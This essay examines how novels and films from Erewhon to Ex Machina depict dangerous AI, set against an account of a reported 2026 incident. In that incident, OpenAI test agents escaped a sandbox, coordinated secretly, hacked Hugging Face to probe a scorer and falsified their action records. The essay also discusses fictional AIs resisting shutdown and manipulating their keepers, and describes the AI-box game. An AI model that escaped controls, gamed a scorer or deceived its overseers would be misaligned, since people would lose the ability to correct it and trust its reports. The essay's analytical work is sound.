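# AI risk in fiction and film: how stories depict AI agents and what audiences take from them

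## What there is to dramatise, and why it is hard

Stories about artificial intelligence (AI) that endangers its makers are older than the computer. They run from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters ban machinery before it can outgrow them, to feature films of 2026. Their villains include HAL 9000 and Skynet, two of the best known in cinema. Most people's picture of dangerous AI comes from such stories. Since about 2014, researchers and campaigners have also written stories to explain a risk they consider real.

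Machines on screen tend to hate people or want to rule them, and they fight a long war that the humans can win. Researchers worry about a system that would be duller to watch. It pursues a goal its makers did not intend, any harm to people would be a side effect, and it is so capable that people can no longer correct it or switch it off.

### The basic terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running programs or sending messages, with little human direction. A chatbot that answers one question is barely an agent, but the same model becomes one when someone gives it a computer and a day's work. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. It requires no ill will. For example, a program that earns points for passing a test may tamper with the test. *Superintelligence*, still hypothetical,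 means an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential dread* is the feeling that humanity's survival or significance is in doubt. A film about a shark can terrify an audience without causing this feeling, because the audience fears a particular attacker. *Systemic risk* is danger that arises from how many firms, states and machines interact, with no single culprit. In a bank run, for example, each depositor acts sensibly by withdrawing money, but the bank still fails.

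### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a real case occurred while OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to its technical report, OpenAI ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access, and disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' true capabilities. Agents in the tests escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online.

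The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an institute that evaluates risks from AI. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another specialist organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that from 8 July OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Some had received an impossible task by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and by the end of 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. AFP's report, published in The Standard as *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack, says report*, puts the number at 688.

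The reported motive is the oddest part. The agents already had a general way to produce the answers that the test asked for. But they wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got those answers, and METR concludes that they attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Hugging Face's investigators instead believed that the intruder was after stored solutions to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR probably has the better evidence, because it had some 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a purpose from actions. But METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable", and its data is missing a small part of the activity.

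OpenAI at first treated the incident as a security problem. Its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

People disagree about how much this incident has to do with human extinction. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, measured against the cheating known six months earlier. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. Exame adds that this is his personal estimate and that failures of this kind do not yield a rate for future catastrophes.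 The same caution applies to Cotra's "halfway". The incident is still a documented example of agents that got past their controls and worked together toward something nobody had asked for.

### What a camera would face

Drama usually needs an antagonist whom the audience can see, but a director filming those days in July would have servers and text to show. AFP's report does offer a villain, an agent called PHASEONE in "the role of ringleader". METR's account is harder to dramatise because two agents used that name. One started the main message board, and the other, its designated successor, handed out work to other agents. The successor was an important coordinator, but METR estimates that it sent only about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. The investigators at first thought PHASEONE was a phase of a larger project, and learned that it was an agent's name only on their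 third visit to OpenAI.

The number of agents also makes the story hard to dramatise. Hugging Face's reconstruction, as IBTimes UK summarises it, describes "an agent" in the singular. Cotra expected a few agents that had broken out separately, or one that had spawned several helpers. She found 1,200, some of which had identical tasks and formed teams with what they called their exact duplicates. Individual agents risked failing their own task so that the rest could learn something, which Cotra calls "peer altruism". A soldier's sacrifice in a war film moves us because there is only one of him. It is not obvious what an audience should feel when a character ends its run early but has a duplicate that is still working.

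The agents' speed makes this even harder to dramatise. Seventy thousand messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July come to about nine a minute, and a person who gave each one ten seconds would need eight days without sleep to get through them. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, or at least one every 25 seconds on average. Suspense depends on people who notice, argue and decide while there is still time, and people do these things slowly. The State of California alleges in a lawsuit that when another OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September, the company detected it within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. A film about those two hours would give its human characters little to do for most of that time.

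Nearly all the action consists of writing. METR reproduces one of the messages, an unbroken string of capitals, underscores and abbreviations that an outsider could not understand. A screenwriter would skip it and choose this line from another agent's reasoning instead: "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". METR describes such passages as expressions of "great excitement", and they do read that way, but the words alone are not enough to tell whether anything was excited. *Anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human feelings, motives or form to something that is not human, is hard to avoid even in a technical report, and would be almost impossible to avoid if an actor voiced the lines.

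The motive itself resists the screen. Villains want revenge, power or money, and an audience can grasp any of these from a look. The agents were trying to get a passing score. The nearest human equivalent is perhaps a student who burgles an office to learn how the examiner marks, and even that student would know what a burglary is for. Journalists reach for the crime story instead. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) ends with the information that the agents "tried to cover tracks", which suggests fugitives who are hiding from the police. The agents did try to falsify the records of their own actions, but Cotra explains that the target of the deception was the automated scorer. (She found it alarming nonetheless, because a human investigator would rely on the same records.)

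*The Hugging Face Incident*, a website for lay readers, puts a moral choice back into the story by retelling it as a countdown: 1,200 agents broke out, 700 hacked a company, 20 wondered whether it was wrong, 3 considered warning humans, and 0 did. The device is effective because it makes a story about a crowd into one about conscience, which anyone can follow. The last figure works better as drama than as evidence, because it means only that METR found no warning in an incomplete set of transcripts. The countdown also attributes every decision to the machines.

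The human decisions came earlier and in several places. OpenAI switched off safeguards for the test. Its technical report lists episodes in May and early July when agents communicated in unexpected ways or caused an outage. The test's developers had unknowingly included impossible tasks, and Hugging Face had weaknesses in its systems. Two other AI developers, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, have reported similar escapes. A story about AI risk on a larger scale would also have to include governments, which can restrain such companies or urge them on.

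On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* describes the case as a battle over whether developers can be held accountable for what their autonomous systems do. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta dismissing "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok"; he blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations. Bonta's account would make a film about corporate negligence, with executives on trial. OpenAI's would make one about systemic risk, without the culprit that a plot needs. That account is convenient for a defendant, though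 it may also be partly true.

Finally, a film needs a clear ending, which the attack on Hugging Face did not have. It wound down after many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and METR does not know why so many stopped at that point. As far as the investigators could tell, nobody stepped in to stop them. An extinction story has a definite ending, but it leaves no survivor to draw a lesson from it. Hollywood generally prefers a human victory, however implausible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "good story bias" for fiction's tendency to favour scenarios that make a good plot. People who get their ideas about the future mainly from films will therefore have seen many stories in which the machines lose.

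### Forms that need no villain

Film-makers can invent what is missing, and most have done so. Other kinds of story can do without some of it. A *parable* is a short invented story that makes one general point. Stephen Hawking told one about an engineer on a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill anyway. Readers don't need to know what the engineer looks like, so the parable avoids the problem of the face, but it also leaves out most of the detail that might show how such a thing would come about.

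In an *allegory*, the characters and events stand for something else throughout, as the farmyard revolt in George Orwell's *Animal Farm* stands for the Russian Revolution and its aftermath. Allegory lets a writer show an invisible danger as a visible one, but some of the audience will take the story literally. In *cosmic horror*, a kind of fiction associated with H. P. Lovecraft, the threat is vast, incomprehensible and indifferent to people. In his story "The Call of Cthulhu", sailors release a being so ancient and large that human concerns mean nothing to it. The fear comes from the lack of a motive that people can understand. A *scenario story* narrates a possible future step by step, with dates, as a forecast or an argument. It can include the firms and states that a two-hour film leaves out, but it can read like a chronology.

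All of these depend to some degree on *narrative transportation*, or absorption in a story, which tends to reduce counter-arguing and make the story's implied claims more persuasive. A viewer absorbed in a submarine film does not ask whether the hull would hold at that depth. The effect works equally well for true and false warnings.

### Fiction before 1968

Writers had imagined most of the possible dangers long before there were AI agents to observe. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein refuses to build his creature a mate because he fears that their descendants would threaten the human species. *Erewhon* treats machines as a line of evolution. Three of its chapters argue that machines improve so much faster than living things that people should stop them early, and the danger they describe doesn't require a villain. Alan Turing referred to the book in 1951 when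 he said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which took the word "robot" from a Slavonic word for forced labour, made the danger visible by having actors play angry artificial servants. The servants revolt, kill most of humanity and in doing so lose the secret of making more robots. Isaac Asimov's stories of the 1940s replaced revolt with rules, his Three Laws of Robotics. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) then showed where a well-meant rule might lead. Its robots, under a directive to guard men from harm, stop people from doing almost anything, which makes the story one of the clearest cases of misalignment in fiction. In the 1960s, writers began to turn to machines without bodies. A telephone network comes to life and takes over the world in Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), the computer in Robert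 Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) is the hero's best friend, and in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) three military computers merge and torture the last five humans out of rage. Heinlein and Ellison made up for the missing body by giving their computers personalities, and in 1968 Stanley Kubrick did so with a calm voice and a red light.

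## The computer as adversary: 2001, Colossus and The Terminator

HAL 9000 runs the spaceship Discovery in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Kubrick directed and wrote with Arthur C. Clarke. The ship is flying to Jupiter with two astronauts awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, and three more in hibernation. HAL beats Poole at chess, praises Bowman's drawings and then reports a fault in an antenna part. The astronauts fetch the part, find nothing wrong with it and plan to disconnect HAL. HAL learns of the plan, kills Poole outside the ship, switches off the sleepers' life support and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and pulls out HAL's modules one at a time, while HAL pleads, loses its memory and finally sings "Daisy Bell".

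Two years later, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* put a computer in charge of nuclear missiles, as *The Terminator* did in 1984. Both films raise the stakes from one crew to all of humanity. The three films differ in the computer's goals and in what the audience sees. These differences matter because people who warn about AI still argue over whether to compare the risk to *The Terminator*.

### HAL's two orders

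*2001* explains very little. After Bowman disconnects HAL, a recorded message from Mission Control plays. According to the message, as quoted by the study site Shmoop, "the first evidence of intelligent life off the Earth" was found eighteen months earlier. It was a black monolith buried on the Moon, and it had sent a single radio signal toward Jupiter. HAL already knew this, but Bowman and Poole did not. Kubrick leaves the audience to connect the secret with the killings.

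Clarke's novel, written alongside the film, links HAL's errors to its orders. HAL's general task is to relay information accurately, but its orders for this voyage require it to hide the purpose from the men it talks to every day. According to LitCharts' *2001*, a study guide to the novel, the strain leads HAL to make errors, though it might still have held out if it had not faced disconnection. In Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), and its 1984 film adaptation, HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, restarts the computer and finds a contradiction in its instructions. He had built HAL for "the accurate processing of information without distortion or concealment", but officials had then ordered it to conceal the purpose of the voyage.

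HAL must tell the crew the truth, but it must also keep the monolith secret from them. It cannot do both while Bowman and Poole are alive. Once they are dead, there is no crew left to inform or deceive, and HAL can complete the mission alone. Killing them satisfies both orders. Nobody who gave the orders wanted that result, but nobody had told HAL which order took priority. This is misalignment without ill will, caused by people on Earth. In Clarke's sequel, the secrecy order comes from a space official, Heywood Floyd, while the film of the sequel blames the White House.

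Kubrick gave a different account, telling Joseph Gelmis in *The Film Director as Superstar* that HAL broke down emotionally because "he could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* presents both readings and notes that early drafts of the script contained the order of secrecy. One draft also had a second HAL on board. Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick* describes its role as explaining the first HAL's behaviour, and reproduces a fragment in which it tells Bowman that he is "doing the right thing". Kubrick cut both the second HAL and a narrator. He defended this kind of ambiguity to Gelmis, saying it lets viewers "fill in" the experience themselves.

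2001 leaves unclear why HAL breaks down. This ambiguity suits the film but makes it less useful as a warning, because each explanation calls for a different remedy. If HAL broke down because it could not admit a mistake, engineers should build computers that can check their own conclusions for error. If the cause was the order to keep secrets, officials should stop giving computers conflicting orders.

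HAL's behavior can also be explained without a breakdown. A system usually can't reach its goal if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist, whatever the goal is. This is an example of what researchers call *instrumental convergence*, in which agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation. HAL gives Bowman this reason at the airlock: "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." Self-doubt and clear orders might not be enough to prevent this, and the designers would have to build a computer that lets people switch it off.

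The science fiction magazine Reactor offers a modern version of this reading, in which HAL isn't evil and has "only a reward function", a score that a system acts to maximise. This fits the plot well but not Kubrick's own view of HAL. He told Gelmis that, according to most advanced computer theorists, a computer cleverer than man would inevitably develop equivalents of fear, love, hate and envy, and that such a machine could have a nervous breakdown, as HAL did.

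*Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020), which republishes a 1990s essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, defines an "intentional system" as one whose behaviour we can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. A chess computer qualifies, and HAL is a much more elaborate case. Bowman and Poole can therefore ask what HAL believes and what it is trying to do without first settling whether it feels anything. When an interviewer in the film asks about HAL's emotions, Bowman replies that nobody can truthfully answer.

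### A voice, a lens and two moving mouths

In the earliest draft of *2001*, HAL was a roughly humanoid robot called Socrates. Kubrick and Clarke removed the body, leaving what Kubrick described to Gelmis as "a voice, a camera lens, and a light". Walsh, in *I'm sorry, Dave. I’m afraid I can’t do that*, describes the "impassive red lenses" distributed throughout the ship. The lenses never change, so HAL's character has to come through in the voice. Kubrick first cast Martin Balsam, found him "a little bit too colloquially American" and replaced him with the Canadian actor Douglas Rain, whose accent he called bland. Rain received only HAL's lines from the script and recorded them over a day and a half. HAL sounds much the same admiring a drawing as refusing to open the door, so his tone gives the audience no warning.

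Some shots in *2001* show what HAL sees, and the most frightening of these is of two men talking. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod to discuss HAL in private. They order HAL to rotate the pod, and when nothing happens, they conclude that it cannot hear them. Kubrick then shows HAL's view through the window as it reads their lips. According to Garfinkel (1997), in *Happy Birthday, HAL*, Clarke did not want this scene because he thought the image of a speaker did not contain enough information for a computer to read lips, but Kubrick insisted on it for dramatic effect. Gizmodo points out that the intermission comes straight afterwards, so people in the cinema were left to think about what they had just learned. *Hal’s Ready for His Close-up*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, compares a shot of the inanimate computer to a close-up of "a character in the throes of a crisis".

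The lesson of this scene applies beyond lip-reading. The astronauts take a precaution, test it and get a reassuring result. HAL later tells Bowman that they had been very thorough "against my hearing you", in an exchange reproduced on a University of Illinois course page. They had tested whether HAL could hear them but overlooked its ability to read lips. OpenAI made a similar mistake in the Hugging Face incident, with agents it had meant to keep isolated from one another.

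The staging also makes HAL sympathetic. In the draft with two HALs, the computer pleads, "I know I've done some bad things", but in the finished film, as Shmoop quotes it, HAL says, "I know I've made some very poor decisions recently". The new line is funnier and more disturbing, because it replaces a confession with something an employee might say at an appraisal. HAL then assures Bowman of its enthusiasm for the mission, a declaration that Dennett places somewhere between sincerity and a "cheap, desperate, canned ploy". A computer that can make its operators pity it has one more way to avoid being switched off. But a viewer who pities HAL may leave with the idea that computers become dangerous when they acquire feelings. The danger is also small in scale, since HAL threatens five people and one man with access to its modules can stop it.

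### Colossus and the order to prevent war

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, which Joseph Sargent directed from a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, the scientist Charles Forbin has built a computer that controls the nuclear weapons of the United States and its allies in order to prevent war. The President proudly calls it "the perfect defense system". Colossus sits inside the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat. These defences are meant to keep an enemy out, but they prevent anyone from reaching its modules.

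Colossus begins by reporting that another system exists. This is Guardian, its Soviet counterpart. Colossus asks for a link to it, a natural request for a computer that has to prevent a war and so needs to predict what the other side's computer will do. The President agrees because he hopes to learn what Guardian can do, and the Soviets agree too. The computers start with simple multiplication, which amuses the people watching. Soon no human can follow the mathematics they are exchanging or interpret the protocol they are using.

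The two leaders fear that the machines are trading secrets, so they cut the link. Both computers demand it back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus launches a missile at a Siberian oil field and Guardian launches one at an air base in Texas. The leaders restore the link. Colossus intercepts the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys the oil field and a nearby town. To hide what happened, the Americans announce that a missile went off course during a test and self-destructed, and the Soviets blame a meteorite.

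The people who built the computers are now the main obstacle to the machines' control of the missiles. Forbin secretly meets his Soviet counterpart, Kuprin, in Europe. When the computers find out, they threaten to strike Moscow unless Soviet agents kill Kuprin, and the agents kill him. Colossus puts Forbin under constant surveillance. His colleagues try to overload the computer with a doctored test program, while the two governments plan to replace the detonation triggers in their missiles with fakes. Colossus, which has merged with Guardian, then orders the governments to aim their missiles at the countries it does not yet control. The conspirators celebrate, because retargeting the missiles gives them a chance to disarm them much sooner.

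Colossus has been watching, and it has the programmers responsible for the overload executed. In a worldwide broadcast, it offers humanity "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied dead". Then it detonates two missiles on American and Soviet territory, killing thousands of people as a warning against further interference. It plans a larger computer complex on Crete, whose 500,000 inhabitants will have to leave. It tells Forbin that people will love it in time. He answers "Never!", and the film ends.

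Colossus never stops doing its job. It has ended the possibility of war between the superpowers, and it tells the world so. Its destruction of a Siberian town could be called an act of war, but the arsenal already worked by threatening mass death so that nobody would fight, and Colossus applies this doctrine to the people who devised it. The order to prevent war left out other things those people cared about, such as their own right to govern themselves and the lives of the people in that town. In its last speeches, Colossus promises more than missile defence, including a "human millennium" free from war. This could be a new goal, or it could equally be an attempt to make people stop resisting, which would serve the old one.

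This makes Colossus a harder case than HAL. Officials could have avoided HAL's dilemma by telling it which order took priority, and in the film of *2010* HAL works normally after Chandra restarts it. Colossus has a single clear order, and better wording would have helped only if someone had thought of everything the order omitted. Nobody can correct the omission afterwards, because Forbin designed the computer to prevent interference. He had a sensible reason, since an enemy might also be able to reach an off switch that the President could reach. The film also shows some systemic risk, as the two governments have built rival machines and both hide the first disaster from their citizens.

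Sargent had even less to show on screen than Kubrick. Colossus communicates through text displays until it designs a voice for itself. The cabinets around it are real computers worth $4.8 million, lent by Control Data Corporation in return for publicity. Most of the fear comes from watching people live under surveillance. To get some privacy, Forbin tells Colossus that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress, and they plan the sabotage in bed. The ruse is comic, but they have nowhere else to talk. Unlike the astronauts in *2001*, whose private conversation HAL can see, Forbin does get privacy, but his plans still fail.

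*Colossus* ends without a rescue, which may have put off some viewers. The film had a budget of $2 million and took $308,828 in the cinemas that the trade paper *Variety* tracked. Dave Kehr of the *Chicago Reader* liked it but complained that the script "lacks an effective ending". But the ending cannot fully explain the low takings, because Universal first opened the film in a single New York cinema without publicity, and its leading actor, Eric Braeden, was little known.

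### Skynet's motive and Schwarzenegger's body

*The Terminator* came out a year after *WarGames*, another film about a military computer. In the future it depicts, machines are at war with humanity. Their computer network, Skynet, sends a cyborg, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, back in time to kill the mother of the man who will lead the human resistance. Most of the film is a chase. Skynet's history takes up only a few lines, which skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes in full. The military trusted a network of defence computers "to run it all". The network became intelligent, saw all people as a threat and "decided our fate in a microsecond".

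*Terminator 2* (1991) gives a slightly longer version. After a funding bill passes, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, and people no longer make the decisions in strategic defence. Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. Humans make the important choices in most of this story. They pay for the system, give it control of the weapons and apparently have no plan for switching it off.

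A viewer could conclude from these lines that people should keep the decision to launch weapons, and that nobody should switch on a system they cannot switch off. In the rest of the first film, the remedy is instead to run from the robot and then destroy it, which saves one woman but does nothing about the defence network. The sequel comes closer to addressing the cause, because its heroes also blow up the research that would have led to Skynet.

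The Terminator's body frightens people more effectively than anything in *Colossus*. Audiences can understand the danger of a man who cannot be hurt without knowing what a defence network is. But the body also draws attention away from Skynet. The BBC's *AI threats* reminds readers that Skynet is the franchise's true villain, which suggests that people forget it. The article appeared in the week in 2023 when prominent researchers warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. It quotes a British television presenter who, while interviewing one of them, said that he had no experience of the subject and thought of the Terminator and Skynet. People also name the film in surveys.

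### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

In March 2021 the journalist Matt Yglesias played a clip of *Terminator 2* on his podcast and asked his guest, Kelsey Piper, whether the danger was real. Piper, who reports on AI risk, replied that the risk does not look much like *The Terminator* and that science fiction had damaged work on it, because people picture robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and shoot everyone, which they find ridiculous. Three years earlier, Sam Harris had called the Terminator scenario "a cartoon fear" in an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence. Yudkowsky complained about journalists who insist on illustrating every article with the robot.

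Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, makes the same complaint in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, objecting that real AI systems "have no malevolence, no human intent to them whatsoever". In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) argues that the danger lies in AI's indifference. Eden adds that the films create a practical problem, because critics attack a film's plot and believe they have refuted the researchers, most of whom explicitly reject the idea of a robot uprising.

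skluug would have answered Yglesias with a yes. On this view, rogue AI makes a plausible story for the same reasons that it is a real concern: people may build an AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Someone who denies the resemblance and then describes machines that exterminate humanity will leave listeners wondering whether they have misunderstood. skluug suspects that embarrassment drives the denials. People find the film silly, advocates do not want to look silly, and so they disown the comparison, including the part they believe.

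skluug also argues that films can win attention for a cause, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroid defence, which gained political support around the time of *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. The example is weaker than it looks. A comet had recently struck Jupiter, which was in the news, and Ord himself is not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

The script does not support the charge of malice. As skluug points out, Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, or because they try to shut it down, and Schwarzenegger plays the killer without emotion. Yet Piper remembered loathing, and Eden calls Skynet malevolent. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in an article that rejected the comparison, wrote that people had built Skynet to slaughter other people. skluug picked Piper and Matthews to make a point, so they cannot show how common such mistakes are. But Piper,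 Eden and Matthews all write about AI risk, and an ordinary viewer is unlikely to remember a few lines of dialogue better than they do. The critics are therefore probably right that the film leaves an impression of malice, although they are wrong about what its characters say.

skluug goes a little too far in calling Skynet's story a plot of instrumental convergence. That idea requires a further goal which survival serves, and the quoted lines never name one. HAL has its mission and Colossus has its peace, so they illustrate the idea better. Eden considers *2001* subtler and more rational than *The Terminator*, which is a fair judgement of the plot, even though Kubrick thought that he was showing a nervous breakdown.

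None of the three films depicts indifference, the motive Eden proposes in place of malevolence. HAL, Colossus and Skynet attack people deliberately, because people stand in their way or might do so, and never harm anyone as a side effect of an unrelated activity. This omission is more serious than the supposed malice, because it suggests that people who do not provoke a powerful machine have nothing to fear from it.

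The objection that these films give AI metal bodies is weaker than it seems. HAL kills with a pod and a life-support system, Colossus kills with missiles and obedient Soviet agents, and Skynet is a network that uses robots as weapons. Some serious forecasts also include weapons. Matthews contrasted *The Terminator* with a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuasion. Christiano later explained that he counts control of the military as a central example. The image of the robot still misleads people about where to look for the first signs of trouble, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need bodies.

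In 2023 the BBC article reassured readers that AI was closer to the talking computer in *Star Trek*, which answers questions, than to Skynet, and that it could not replace the crew. This was reasonable at the time. In that incident three years later, OpenAI's agents were still far from controlling an arsenal, but they pursued something their makers did not intend, as in skluug's second premise.

The critics' best point is that the humans in *The Terminator* can win the war. skluug concedes that the fight is roughly fair and that the machines never do anything particularly clever, and suggests that advocates should then call the risk "worse than Terminator". skluug explains that there would be no film if the humans had no chance. But the humans in *Colossus* have no chance, and Sargent keeps the story going by giving them a plan that seems to be working until the audience learns, near the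 end, that Colossus knew about it.

*Terminator 2* also has the danger begin when Skynet becomes self-aware. Neither of skluug's premises involves awareness, and a viewer who takes the line seriously may not worry about what a computer controls until the computer becomes self-aware.

People on the two sides partly want different things from the comparison. skluug wants listeners to grasp that the matter is enormously important, and a famous film about the near-extinction of humanity does that well. Piper and Eden want listeners to believe an argument about causes, and the film makes that harder. Javorsky would rather replace the story, and her institute has sponsored contests for fiction and television scripts in which AI turns out well. Such stories may give people something to aim for, but they do not explain how things could go wrong. Of the three films, *Colossus* explains this best,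 because people give a machine a clear order, the machine carries it out, and they have no way to take the order back. But a speaker who compares AI risk to *Colossus* will usually have to tell the plot first.

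## The machine with a human face or voice: Ex Machina and Her

Colossus has no face, and HAL has only a calm voice and a lens. In the 2010s, two films made AI human enough for someone to fall in love with it. In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), a young programmer helps a robot with a woman's face escape from the man who built her. In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a lonely writer falls in love with his computer's operating system, which has only a voice. Unlike Colossus and HAL, which control missiles and a spaceship, each of these AIs gets its way mostly by talking to one man.

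### Who tests whom in *Ex Machina*

In *Ex Machina*, Caleb Smith, who works for the world's most popular search engine, Blue Book, wins a week at the remote house of its chief executive, Nathan Bateman. After Caleb signs a nondisclosure agreement, Nathan reveals that he has built an AI, Ava, and asks him to take part in a Turing test. In the usual test, a person converses with a hidden computer, which passes if the person takes it for human. Nathan instead lets Caleb see Ava, who has a woman's face and a transparent torso full of machinery. He wants to show Caleb that she is a robot and then "see if you still feel she has consciousness". Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics who advised the film's director, Alex Garland, calls this the "Garland test" in Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017).

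On the second day, Caleb tells Nathan that testing Ava through conversation is like testing a chess computer only by playing chess, which shows whether it makes good moves but not whether it knows what chess is. He means that Ava might be simulating a mind. He does not consider that the same problem applies to her intentions, because a conversation mainly shows how well she talks.

Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)* reproduces the dialogue session by session, so it is easy to follow how Ava takes over the test. In the second session she objects that Caleb learns about her while she learns nothing about him, and that friendships do not work like that. He tells her that he is single and that his parents died in a car crash. Then a power failure shuts off Nathan's cameras, and Ava warns Caleb not to trust Nathan. When Nathan asks what happened during the power cut, Caleb lies and keeps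 her warning secret.

In the third session Ava puts on a dress and tells Caleb that his "micro expressions" show he is attracted to her. Nathan taught her to read faces by secretly tapping the world's phone cameras. In the fourth she reveals that she causes the power cuts to see how the two of them behave when nobody is watching. By the fifth she is questioning Caleb and catching his lies. She asks what will happen if she fails, and adds, "Do you have people who test you and might switch you off?" Caleb does not, and he cannot answer when she asks why she does.

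Nathan later mentions that he plans a new model and will erase Ava's memories to make it. Caleb thinks of this as killing her and promises to get her out. On the last day, Nathan reveals that he has been watching them through a battery-powered camera. He chose Caleb for his emotional profile, and the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to escape. But Caleb has already reprogrammed the doors to open when the power fails. Ava walks out and stabs Nathan to death with the help of Kyoko, an android he uses as a servant. She covers her machinery with skin from older models, leaves Caleb locked in the building and flies away in the helicopter that was coming for him.

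In *Ex Machina*, Caleb is testing whether Ava is conscious, Nathan is testing whether she can manipulate Caleb, and Ava is testing whether Caleb will help her. Only Nathan and Ava get clear answers. Nathan thinks Ava's success also answers Caleb's question, since only a conscious being could have manipulated him so well. This does not follow, because Ava needed an accurate picture of what Caleb wanted and what he would do about it, and a system might have that without feeling anything. Dennett made a similar distinction between HAL's aims and its feelings.

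### What Ava wants

Ava says a lot about her aims, and most of it is true. In the third session she tells Caleb that she would like to visit a busy city intersection, and at the end of the film she goes to one. She wants to leave, and she does not want Nathan to switch her off. She is also right that Nathan lies, since he told Caleb that the visit was a lottery prize. Her claim that she wants to be with Caleb is the doubtful one.

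Caleb relies on that statement more than on any other. He reasons, roughly, that Ava is fond of him and so would not harm him. This would be a risky inference even if the fondness were real, because people sometimes abandon those they like when they have enough to gain. Ava has something to gain by abandoning Caleb, because he knows she is a robot and she is about to pass for a human being. Garland never explains why she leaves him behind, but a wish to stay free would be enough, whatever she feels, which makes this another example of instrumental convergence.

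The ending shocks many viewers because Garland has led them to make Caleb's mistake. In KUNC's *More Fear of Human Intelligence Than Artificial Intelligence in Ex Machina* (2015), he says that "the trick of the film" is to present something that is unambiguously a machine and then gradually remove the viewer's sense that it is one. The machinery stays visible, and viewers can hear it move. When Ava first appears, the music has a romantic sound that would suit a love scene, and Garland confirms in WFDD's *More Fear of Human Intelligence Than Artificial Intelligence in Ex Machina* that he intended this. He also wanted the chimes to suggest a nursery. (It is hard to write about Ava without calling her "she", which is already part of the effect.)

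Film Inquiry's *Fantasy Science Pt. 2* contains a typical mixture of reactions. The reviewer thinks Ava behaved exactly as any human prisoner would have, but also found it "frankly, frightening" to see her leave Caleb to die. Her imprisonment explains why she kills her jailer better than it explains why she abandons the man who unlocked the door, and viewers who had attributed her behaviour to affection for him have to find another explanation.

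### The AI box

Eliezer Yudkowsky had staged a similar situation as a game in 2002. The game grew out of a common proposal to keep a powerful AI safe by sealing it in hardware where it could only talk to its programmers, until they were convinced they could trust it. Yudkowsky thought an AI much more intelligent than people would talk them into letting it out. Others could not imagine anything it could say that would persuade them.

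In the "AI box" role-play, two people meet in a private chat channel. One plays an AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who decides whether to release it. The gatekeeper can resolve beforehand never to give in, but must keep talking for at least two hours. The AI player may use any argument and may lie, but cannot offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily, so being tricked into typing the words does not count. The gatekeeper can resist with good or bad logic, or simply refuse. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays a small sum, which was $10 and $20 in the first two games. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome. Yudkowsky warns that the results are "strictly anecdotal evidence".

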